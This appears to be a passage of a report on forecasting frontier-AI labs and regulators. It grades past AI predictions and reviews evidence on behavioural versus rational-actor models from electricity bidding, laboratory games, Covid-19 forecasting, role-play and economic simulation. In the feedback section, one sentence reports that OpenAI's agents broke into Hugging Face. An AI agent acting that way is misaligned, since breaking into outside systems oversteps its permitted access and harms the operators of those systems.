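The three scores average 0.26, about what a forecaster would get by answering 50% each time. A forecaster who expected nothing to change and gave each change a 10% chance would have scored 0.81. Three decisions by one company in one year can't show which approach is better. The fourth question became void because OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework. Question writers could keep questions from being voided this way by stating what happens if a lab changes its categories.

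Many of the forecasters expected labs to avoid reporting high scores on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, because such scores would attract scrutiny. The median forecast for the best reported score was 62%, but the actual best was 82%. Epoch AI thinks the forecast was too low partly because of this reasoning and partly because forecasters failed to extrapolate existing trends.

The worst miss was on revenue. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, forecast about $17 billion, according to Planned Obsolescence. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, which a model that extrapolates past growth might also predict. Some of the error came from a starting figure that was months out of date.

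Forecasts of rivalry and strategy have a mixed record too. AI 2027 forecast that the leading company would be 3 to 9 months ahead of its competitors in late 2025, but its authors now think the lead was 0 to 2 months. *Grading Our 2025 AI Predictions* (Toews, 2025) marked as wrong a forecast that Meta would start charging for its Llama models.

On governments, a Metaculus question about whether Anthropic would be a designated supply-chain risk on 1 May 2026 resolved Yes. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) grades a forecast that President Trump would ban state AI laws by executive order and that the Supreme Court would strike the order down. It gave the forecast a "partial" because Trump's order pressured the states through lawsuits and funding instead of banning their laws, and no such ruling followed. Separate questions about the order and the ruling would have given clearer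 answers.

The report's own team grades its forecasts. One forecast was that a major lab would return to open models to please the US administration. The team counted this as a hit, citing Nvidia and two smaller developers, Poolside and Reflection. Of the report's 69 graded forecasts since 2018, 48% were hits. The forecasts don't include probabilities, so nobody can compute a Brier score or say whether 48% is good for forecasts that are often deliberately bold.

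None of these forecasts came from an equilibrium model or a simulation of decision rules, so no registered test has yet compared the two approaches on AI labs or their regulators. For the next round of the survey, which closes at the end of December 2026, Cotra has forecast $110 billion in combined annualised revenue for the same three companies, with a one-in-five chance that it exceeds $300 billion. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue alone was about $68 billion at an annual rate.

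## When behavioural models forecast better, and when they do not

Outside AI, researchers have compared behavioural and rational-actor forecasts, or close relatives of them, on electricity bids, laboratory games, epidemics, negotiations and national economies. Neither approach was more accurate in every case, but we can check whether the conditions under which each did better also hold for frontier AI.

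### New markets and settled ones

An electricity grid needs some power stations to stand ready to raise or lower their output within seconds, a service called *frequency response*. British stations had to provide it at a fixed price of about £1.7 per megawatt-hour until November 2005, when the regulator let each one name its own price every month. In *Just starting out*, Doraszelski, Lewis and Pakes (2017) followed the bids for six years.

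None of the firms had sold the service this way before. The average price rose from £3.1 to £7.2 by February 2007, fell to £4.8 by May 2009, then stayed between £4.3 and £5.1 until the study ended in October 2011. Demand and the set of competitors hardly changed until mid-2009, so Doraszelski and colleagues attribute the swings mainly to firms learning how to bid.

They then compared an equilibrium model with learning models. In the equilibrium model, every firm bids its best response to what its rivals are about to do. In the learning models, each firm chooses the price that would earn it the most if its rivals repeated their past bids. In some of these, firms also re-estimate each month how readily the grid operator would switch to a cheaper station. The table gives each model's average error in predicting the next month's price, in pounds per megawatt-hour.

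| Model | March 2007 to May 2009 | June 2009 to October 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals will repeat last month's bids; firms re-estimate demand | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Rivals will bid as in all past months, weighted equally; firms re-estimate demand | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| Equilibrium; firms re-estimate demand | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| Equilibrium; firms know demand from the start | 0.53 | 0.17 |

While prices were falling, the best learning rule cut the error by a third or more. Its average error was only 0.31 even when Doraszelski and colleagues ran it forward for 27 months on its own predictions, without correcting it against actual bids. But a rule that gave equal weight to all past months did no better than equilibrium, because firms using it would have kept expecting the high bids of the bubble.

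Once the market had settled, the equilibrium model was almost as accurate as the best learning rule, even though fuel prices and the number of active stations were changing by then. Settling took about three and a half years, or 42 monthly rounds. Other new markets have taken a similar time. Doraszelski and colleagues cite a study that concluded that the American market for permits to emit sulphur dioxide had become reasonably efficient within four years.

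The comparison isn't an out-of-sample test, because the models used information from after the months they were predicting. Doraszelski and colleagues estimated the firms' costs from the settled period, assuming that firms made no systematic mistakes then, and most of the demand figures come from all six years. Both kinds of model had this advantage, so the gap between them is still informative. The study also leaves out the first sixteen months, when some firms experimented, others copied the leader and others did nothing, behaviour that neither kind of model could explain.

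Mistakes cost firms little in this market, which may be why learning took so long. The largest firms' bids were typically 15% to 20% away from the price that would have been best in hindsight, yet none of the ten lost more than about 8% of its profit as a result. An AI lab that misjudges a release could lose far more, and so might learn faster. But labs might also learn more slowly, because they see little of each other's safety work or costs, whereas the grid operator published every firm's bids and sales. If a lab makes a major release every eight weeks, 42 rounds take about six and a half years, and AI has never stayed the same for that long.

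### Complicated one-off choices

People have even less chance to learn when they face a decision only once. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, recorded 93,460 choices in 2,416 games. In each game, two players chose between two options at the same time. No player saw the same game twice, and none got feedback until the end.

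An invented game between two labs shows how equilibrium and behavioural forecasts can differ. Lab 1 earns 15 if it delays its launch, whatever Lab 2 does. If it launches now, it earns 40 if Lab 2 waits and nothing if Lab 2 launches too. Lab 2 earns 20 by launching and 10 by waiting, whatever Lab 1 does. In equilibrium, Lab 1 works out that Lab 2 will launch, so it delays. A *one-step thinker* in charge of Lab 1 assumes Lab 2 is equally likely to launch or wait, expects to earn 20 from launching, and launches.

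The behavioural models also allow for *noise*, meaning that people usually but not always choose the option they think is better. The formula is the same as the one for copying a more successful rival, except that it uses the gap in expected payoff between the two options instead of the gap in results.

Zhu and colleagues scored each model by its *completeness*, a scale on which random guessing gets 0% and a neural network trained on the same kind of data gets 100%. Equilibrium scored 22%. A model of risk-averse players who reason one step, with some noise, scored 82%, and letting its settings vary from game to game raised that to 97%. The researchers tested every model on games they had not used to fit it.

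The settings vary because some games are harder to think through. People's choices responded less to the payoffs in games that required more steps of reasoning or had harder trade-offs. A second experiment with 500 new games confirmed this. A modeller who measures how strongly labs respond to incentives in a simple decision, such as a price cut, should therefore expect a weaker response in a complicated one, such as whether to join a pause.

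Participants made quick decisions for small rewards, earning $2 for ten minutes and up to 50 cents more, according to Zhu, Peterson and colleagues' 2024 preprint. The study also left out games in which the only equilibrium requires players to choose at random. A lab's board has months to think and can hire advisers, so equilibrium predictions would probably do better than 22% on its decisions, but nobody knows how much better.

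### How many steps ahead

In *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004) measured how far ahead different groups think. In their model, some players choose at random. One-step thinkers respond to those random players, two-step thinkers respond to a mixture of random players and one-step thinkers, and so on. Each player believes everyone else thinks fewer steps ahead. An average of about 1.5 steps fitted results from many games, and the model fitted better than equilibrium predictions in every data set they tried.

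In one game, players try to guess two-thirds of the average guess, and the equilibrium is zero. A group of 20 chief executives guessed 37.9 on average, close to the 37.0 average for a group of 80-year-olds. Portfolio managers averaged 24.3 and game theorists 19.1. Running a company does not seem to bring people closer to equilibrium in an unfamiliar game, although 20 executives is a small sample. Raising the stakes from $1 to $4 in a related game roughly doubled the estimated number of steps of reasoning. In the guessing game, groups also move close to zero with repeated play.

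The thinking-steps model predicted badly in three of the games because many players chose the equilibrium option, which no number of thinking steps leads to. A modeller who always assumed 1.5 steps would have missed those choices.

### Agreements that need everyone

Camerer and colleagues' model can often pick out one of several equilibria. In one game, each player can join a project or stay out. Joining pays 1 if everyone joins and nothing otherwise, while staying out always pays *x*, an amount between 0 and 1. Everyone joining and nobody joining are both equilibria.

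A one-step thinker treats each of the others as a coin toss. With one other player, the chance that everyone else joins is a half, so the thinker joins if *x* is below 0.5. With two others, the chance is a quarter, so the threshold falls to 0.25. Players who reason more steps ahead make the same choice. At *x* = 0.4, the model predicts that about 89% of players will join in a two-player game but only about 11% in a three-player game. In experiments, larger groups also end up in the worse equilibrium more often.

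When a pause needs all six labs to join, the same arithmetic gives each lab a 1 in 32 chance that the other five will. A lab would then join only if staying out were worth less than about 3% of what a successful pause would be worth. That is surely too pessimistic, because executives talk to each other and don't assume that each rival is equally likely to join or stay out. The more useful result is that an agreement between two labs should be easier to reach than one among six, even if both would be equilibria.

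Learning models can also help forecasters choose between equilibria. In NBER's *Firm Learning and Market Equilibrium*, Pakes argues that realistically modelling how firms react to a change might show which equilibrium they are likely to reach. *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, a survey, similarly argues that modelling limited reasoning can improve predictions of where players end up, even if they eventually learn to play an equilibrium. Forecasters need this help in Fudenberg and Koh's middle region, where two labs might race or pace.

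### When mistakes cancel out

Equilibrium can also predict well on the first try. Suppose that 100 firms decide at the same time whether to enter a market with room for 30. A firm that enters earns 1 if at most 30 enter and nothing if more do, and a firm that stays out earns 0.5. In equilibrium, about 30 enter. In experiments like this, the number of entrants comes close to the room available, even though the players can't communicate and have had no practice.

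Camerer and colleagues' model explains how this happens. With an average of 1.5 thinking steps, about 22 of the 100 firms choose at random, and 11 of them enter. The 33 one-step thinkers expect half of all firms to enter, which is too many, so they stay out. The 25 two-step thinkers predict that the one-step thinkers will stay out, so they expect only 20% of firms to enter, and they go in. The remaining firms expect the market to be full and stay out. In total, 36 firms enter. No firm has solved for the equilibrium, but because the firms reason differently, most of their errors cancel out.

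The match isn't perfect. With room for 70 firms, the same model predicts that 64 will enter, and real players also tend to enter too often when there is little room and too rarely when there is plenty. Equilibrium is simpler, and a forecaster who only needs the total would still lose little by using it, but it gives no information about which firms would enter.

In the entry game, one firm's mistake gives the others a reason to do the opposite. If too many firms seem likely to enter, it makes sense to stay out. In the guessing game, a high guess by some players makes a higher guess better for everyone, so one player's mistake pushes the others in the same direction. Decisions about AI include both types. A start-up deciding whether to offer yet another coding assistant is playing something like the entry game. A lab that cuts its safety tests because it expects its rivals to cut theirs is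 in a game of the second type.

Even in an entry game, firms can choose badly if they have to decide long before they can see how many others are entering, as the beer game and the camcorder simulation showed for capacity decisions.

### Epidemics and feedback

*Enhancing long-term forecasting* (Rahmandad, Xu and Ghaffarzadegan, 2022) examined 490,210 forecasts of weekly Covid-19 deaths in the United States, made by 61 models between April 2020 and March 2021 for up to 20 weeks ahead.

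Many of these models tracked people as they moved from susceptible to infected to recovered or dead. The hard part was predicting how quickly infected people would pass on the disease, because that depends on how careful everyone is. People stay at home and governments order closures when deaths rise, then relax when deaths fall. *Implicit feedback policies for COVID-19* notes that only one of the models used to forecast deaths explicitly assumed that policy would change as the epidemic got worse. *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models* offers the response to rising deaths as the likely reason many transmission models predicted too much growth.

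Rahmandad and colleagues built a deliberately simple model that included the reaction. Transmission is multiplied by

1/(1 + α*f*)^γ

where *f* is the risk of death as people currently perceive it, and α and γ measure how strongly they respond. With invented values of α*f* = 1 and γ = 2, transmission drops to a quarter of its normal rate. If perceived risk then halves, transmission recovers to 44%. Perceived risk lags behind actual deaths, and the lag can be shorter when deaths are rising than when they are falling.

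This model outperformed the median of all the forecasts, which is hard to beat because extreme forecasts have little effect on it. It ranked second among the individual models for forecasts more than five weeks ahead. When the researchers removed only the behavioural response, the model did worse than the median and most of the other models.

A simple forecast that deaths would stay at their latest level also beat many of the 61 models. Feedback explains this too, because people become more cautious as deaths rise and less cautious as they fall, which keeps pulling the epidemic back to a point where each infected person infects about one other. If AI incidents and restrictions balance each other in a similar way, a forecast of about as many incidents next year as this year could be hard to beat, so modellers should include it as a baseline.

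Rahmandad and colleagues acknowledge their study's limits. They built their model after the events and may have benefited from hindsight, although they fitted it only to data available before each forecast. Epidemics in different states rose and fell together, so a model that predicted one national peak correctly scored well in dozens of states at once. The study also ends before mass vaccination and the Delta variant changed the relation between infections and deaths.

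The test is also of limited use for choosing between behavioural and rational-actor models, because it compared a model that included people's reactions with models that mostly left them out. Economists have built epidemic models in which people choose the level of caution that is best for them, and those can produce feedback too. The result strongly supports including reactions but only weakly supports any particular account of how people decide.

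Frontier AI has a feedback loop like the one in the Covid epidemic, because advances in capability prompt responses that can affect further progress. OpenAI paused training after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and the US government restricted AI models after a jump in their abilities. Forecasting models that assume capability grows at a fixed rate whatever happens make the same assumption that failed for Covid. However, modellers have much less data for estimating the response to AI than they had for Covid, which produced new figures every week in more than 50 places.

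### A few parties in conflict

In an epidemic, millions of people react and their differences average out, but the outcome of a dispute between two or three organisations depends on what each of them does next. In a 2002 study, the forecasting researcher Kesten Green compared ways of predicting such disputes, using six real conflicts. People who did not know the outcomes read a description of each conflict and predicted what the parties had decided. Game theorists were right in 37% of their forecasts, and other participants relying on their own judgement in 28%. When Green had groups of participants take the parties' roles and negotiate with each other, their decisions matched the real ones 64% of the time.

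Green and J. Scott Armstrong later tested whether imagining the other side's position was enough. In a 2011 study of nine conflicts, they asked people to think carefully about how each party would see the situation, without acting it out. Novices got 33% right and more experienced participants 31%, against 28% for guessing. Groups that acted out the same conflicts got 60%. Role-play seems to help because the players respond to each other's moves, which is hard to do in one's head.

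Six or nine conflicts is a small sample, and all the forecasts about one conflict are scored against the same outcome. The 2002 study tested game theorists' predictions rather than a game-theoretic model with carefully measured payoffs. Even so, a gap of 27 percentage points is large enough to make role-play worth trying on AI disputes.

The usual AI race games are not designed for forecasting. In Intelligence Rising, for example, a facilitator and dice decide much of what happens over an imagined decade. To copy Green's method, a modeller would describe one upcoming real decision, such as whether two named labs will accept a government's request to delay a model, and have many separate groups act it out. The share of groups that reach each decision is the forecast, which the modeller can record before the real parties decide.

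### Whole economies

Forecasts of national economies involve far more actors. An *agent-based model* simulates many individual households, firms and banks, each following its own rules, and adds up the results. *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model* (Poledna, Miess and colleagues, 2022) compares the out-of-sample forecasts of one such model with those of two standard types of model. The researchers built theirs for a small open economy from national accounts, government statistics, and census and business data. One of the standard types is purely statistical and predicts each quantity from the past values of several quantities. The other, the *dynamic stochastic general equilibrium* (DSGE) model, is a rational-actor model in which households and firms plan ahead.

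Poledna and colleagues describe their model as the first agent-based model that "can compete with" both benchmarks. An earlier version of the study, *Economic Forecasting with an Agent-Based Model* (Poledna, Miess and Hommes, 2020), claimed that the model significantly outperformed them in the long run, but the published abstract omits this claim. *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model* (2024), which extends the model, says only that the predictions of such models have in some cases been as good as or better than those of standard models. In ordinary times, then, agent-based models appear to forecast about as well as the benchmarks, but matching them took a great deal of data.

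The case for agent-based models is stronger for crises. The Unassuming Economist's *Forecasting economic crises* quotes Cars Hommes and Sebastian Poledna's explanation that economists usually solve a DSGE model by approximating it with straight-line relationships around a normal state of the economy. This removes the feedback loops that turn a small fall into a collapse. An agent-based simulation doesn't need the approximation. The problem lies more in how economists solve rational-actor models than in the assumption of rationality, since a model of forward-looking firms could keep its feedback loops if economists solved it without the approximation.

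Little of this transfers directly to the labs. An economy has many firms, whose individual oddities partly cancel out, while the AI frontier has perhaps half a dozen. Agent-based methods suit the labs' customers better, such as the thousands of companies deciding whether to buy AI services.

### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas set out an objection that applies to any model fitted to past behaviour. People adapt their habits to the conditions they live in, so if a government changes those conditions, the habits change too, and the model goes wrong just when officials want to use it. Lucas was writing about the models governments used to plan economic policy. For example, past data seemed to show that higher inflation came with lower unemployment. But if a government deliberately raises inflation to create jobs, workers and firms come to expect it and build it into wages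 and prices, and the jobs don't appear.

A rule for predicting when AI labs release models could fail in the same way. Suppose a modeller finds that labs are 2.4 times as likely to release a model in the week after a rival does. Then a new law requires 30 days' notice before any launch. Labs can no longer respond within a week, and they might file notices early to keep their options open. The estimate of 2.4 came from a period when labs could launch whenever they liked.

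Rational-actor modellers answer the critique by starting from things they do not expect policy to change, such as what actors want and what their technology can do, and working out the new behaviour from those. In the notice example, they would ask which release date is best for a lab that must announce it a month ahead.

Behavioural modellers reply that the supposedly fixed foundations may also change. Gan's model of the race, for example, depends on how strongly a head start shifts the market, and a law that made customers care more about audits would alter that. They also argue that firms can be slow to adjust. When the rules of the British electricity market changed completely in 2005, firms took more than three years to reach the new equilibrium, so a model that assumed they reached it immediately gave worse forecasts during those years.

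A modeller can also include how decision rules change. In the best electricity model, firms' bids changed every month because their beliefs did, while the method of forming beliefs stayed the same. That model could still fail if firms changed how they learn. Covid models that kept transmission fixed had the flaw Lucas described, because people became more careful. Adding a rule for caution corrected this, but vaccination and new variants could make that rule out of date too.

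The critique matters more when actors can adjust quickly. Network Law Review's *Lessons From Empirical Work on Market Dynamics* warns that ignoring companies' ability to change their products can ruin a forecast even in the very short run. It cites a study of what would have happened to the American truck market if General Motors and Chrysler had closed their truck divisions in the 2008–10 recession. Trucks are modular, so the surviving makers could have offered new combinations of cab and trailer quickly and cheaply. A forecast that let them change only their prices would have missed these new products.

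AI labs can change a price or a launch date within days, but they need a year or more to change their computing capacity. A rule fitted to prices may therefore fail soon after a new law, while one fitted to capacity may last long enough to be useful. Labs also change their own policies without government prompting. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, and OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework by August.

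Publishing a forecast can change behaviour too. *A note on the effects of epidemic forecasts on epidemic dynamics* contrasts epidemics with the weather, which forecasts do not affect. If a widely read forecast gave a 70% chance that Congress would require licences for AI models next year, labs might lobby harder or release models sooner, and the forecast would then be out of date. This problem affects both kinds of model equally.

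### Advice from AI

If executives and officials get good advice from AI, limited attention and calculation may constrain them less, and their decisions could move closer to what a rational-actor model predicts.

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) tested AI judgement on a business question whose answer nobody knew. In the autumn of 2025, the researchers took 30 technology projects that were still raising money on Kickstarter, a website where the public funds new products. Language models read an anonymous 500-word summary of each project and predicted which project in each pair would raise more. So did 346 people with management experience, and three investors with MBA training ranked all 30. The researchers published the predictions before the results were in.

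The best model was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the final ranking, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. The three investors' correlations ranged from 0.04 to 0.45, and the correlation for the managers' combined ranking was 0.19. Gemini put 79% of pairs in the right order, compared with 67% for the best investor, although the paper's introduction and discussion give that investor about 60%. Averaging the best investor's ranking with Gemini's lowered the correlation to 0.67.

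With only 30 projects, the gap between Gemini and the best investor could be luck (*p* = 0.063). The managers also did well at picking the projects that raised the most, which matters most to an investor. The five projects they ranked highest raised 85% as much as the true top five, compared with 50% for the best investor's picks. The AI models had lower correlations in a second round, which had 26 projects and no human participants. The models were all available by the autumn of 2025, so current ones may do better.

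Csaszar and colleagues point out that the projects in their study did not react to the forecasts or to each other. Rivals and regulators do react, which is most of what makes them difficult to predict. A lab could use AI to judge demand for a product much more accurately and still be no better at predicting whether its main competitor will keep a promise. AI advice also doesn't remove the incentives, internal disputes and deadlines that shape a company's choices.

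If firms took advice from the same AI model, outcomes could even move away from equilibrium. Most versions of GPT-5 ranked the projects in almost the same way, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.97. In the entry game, the total number of entrants was right because firms reasoned differently. If all 100 firms took the same advice, they would either all enter or all stay out, unless the adviser told each one to enter with a 30% chance. AI labs mostly build their own models, so they might get more varied advice than companies that all use the same one.

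### Which conditions frontier AI meets

In the table, "inferred" marks a result from another field that nobody has confirmed for AI companies, investors or regulators. The last column is a judgement about frontier AI in December 2026.

| Condition | What has forecast better | Source of the evidence | Does frontier AI meet it now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms have had few rounds to learn a new market | Learning rules that favour recent events | Inferred from British electricity bids | Yes. Products and rivals keep changing before firms can settle |
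| Firms have had many rounds in stable conditions | Equilibrium, about as well as learning rules | Inferred from British electricity bids | No |
| Actors face a complicated choice only once | Models of limited reasoning | Inferred from laboratory games. In the AI race game with volunteers, equilibrium also predicted badly | Mostly. Labs have more time and advice than volunteers |
| An agreement works only if everyone joins | Limited reasoning, which picks one outcome where equilibrium allows several | Inferred from coordination games | Possibly, for an industry-wide slowdown |
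| One actor's mistake gives others a reason to do the opposite | Equilibrium, for totals | Inferred from market-entry games | Partly. It fits entry into crowded product markets but not races on safety |
| People react to the thing being forecast | Models that include the reaction | Inferred from Covid-19 deaths | Yes. Incidents have led to pauses and restrictions |
| A few parties negotiate or fight | Role-play | Inferred from six to nine non-AI conflicts | Yes |
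| Thousands of different firms and households interact | Neither clearly. Agent-based and standard models are close | Inferred from national economies | No for the labs, yes for their customers |
| Demand grows fast and capacity arrives late | Ordering rules with delays | Inferred from the beer game and a simulated market | Partly. The delay is there, but demand has not yet peaked |
| Policy or incentives change | Models whose actors adjust, at a realistic speed | Inferred from economic theory and from the electricity and truck markets | Yes, several times in 2026 |
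| Decision-makers have strong AI advice | Possibly rational-actor models, but nobody has tested this | Inferred from crowdfunding forecasts | Partly. The advice exists, but how far boards and officials follow it is unknown |
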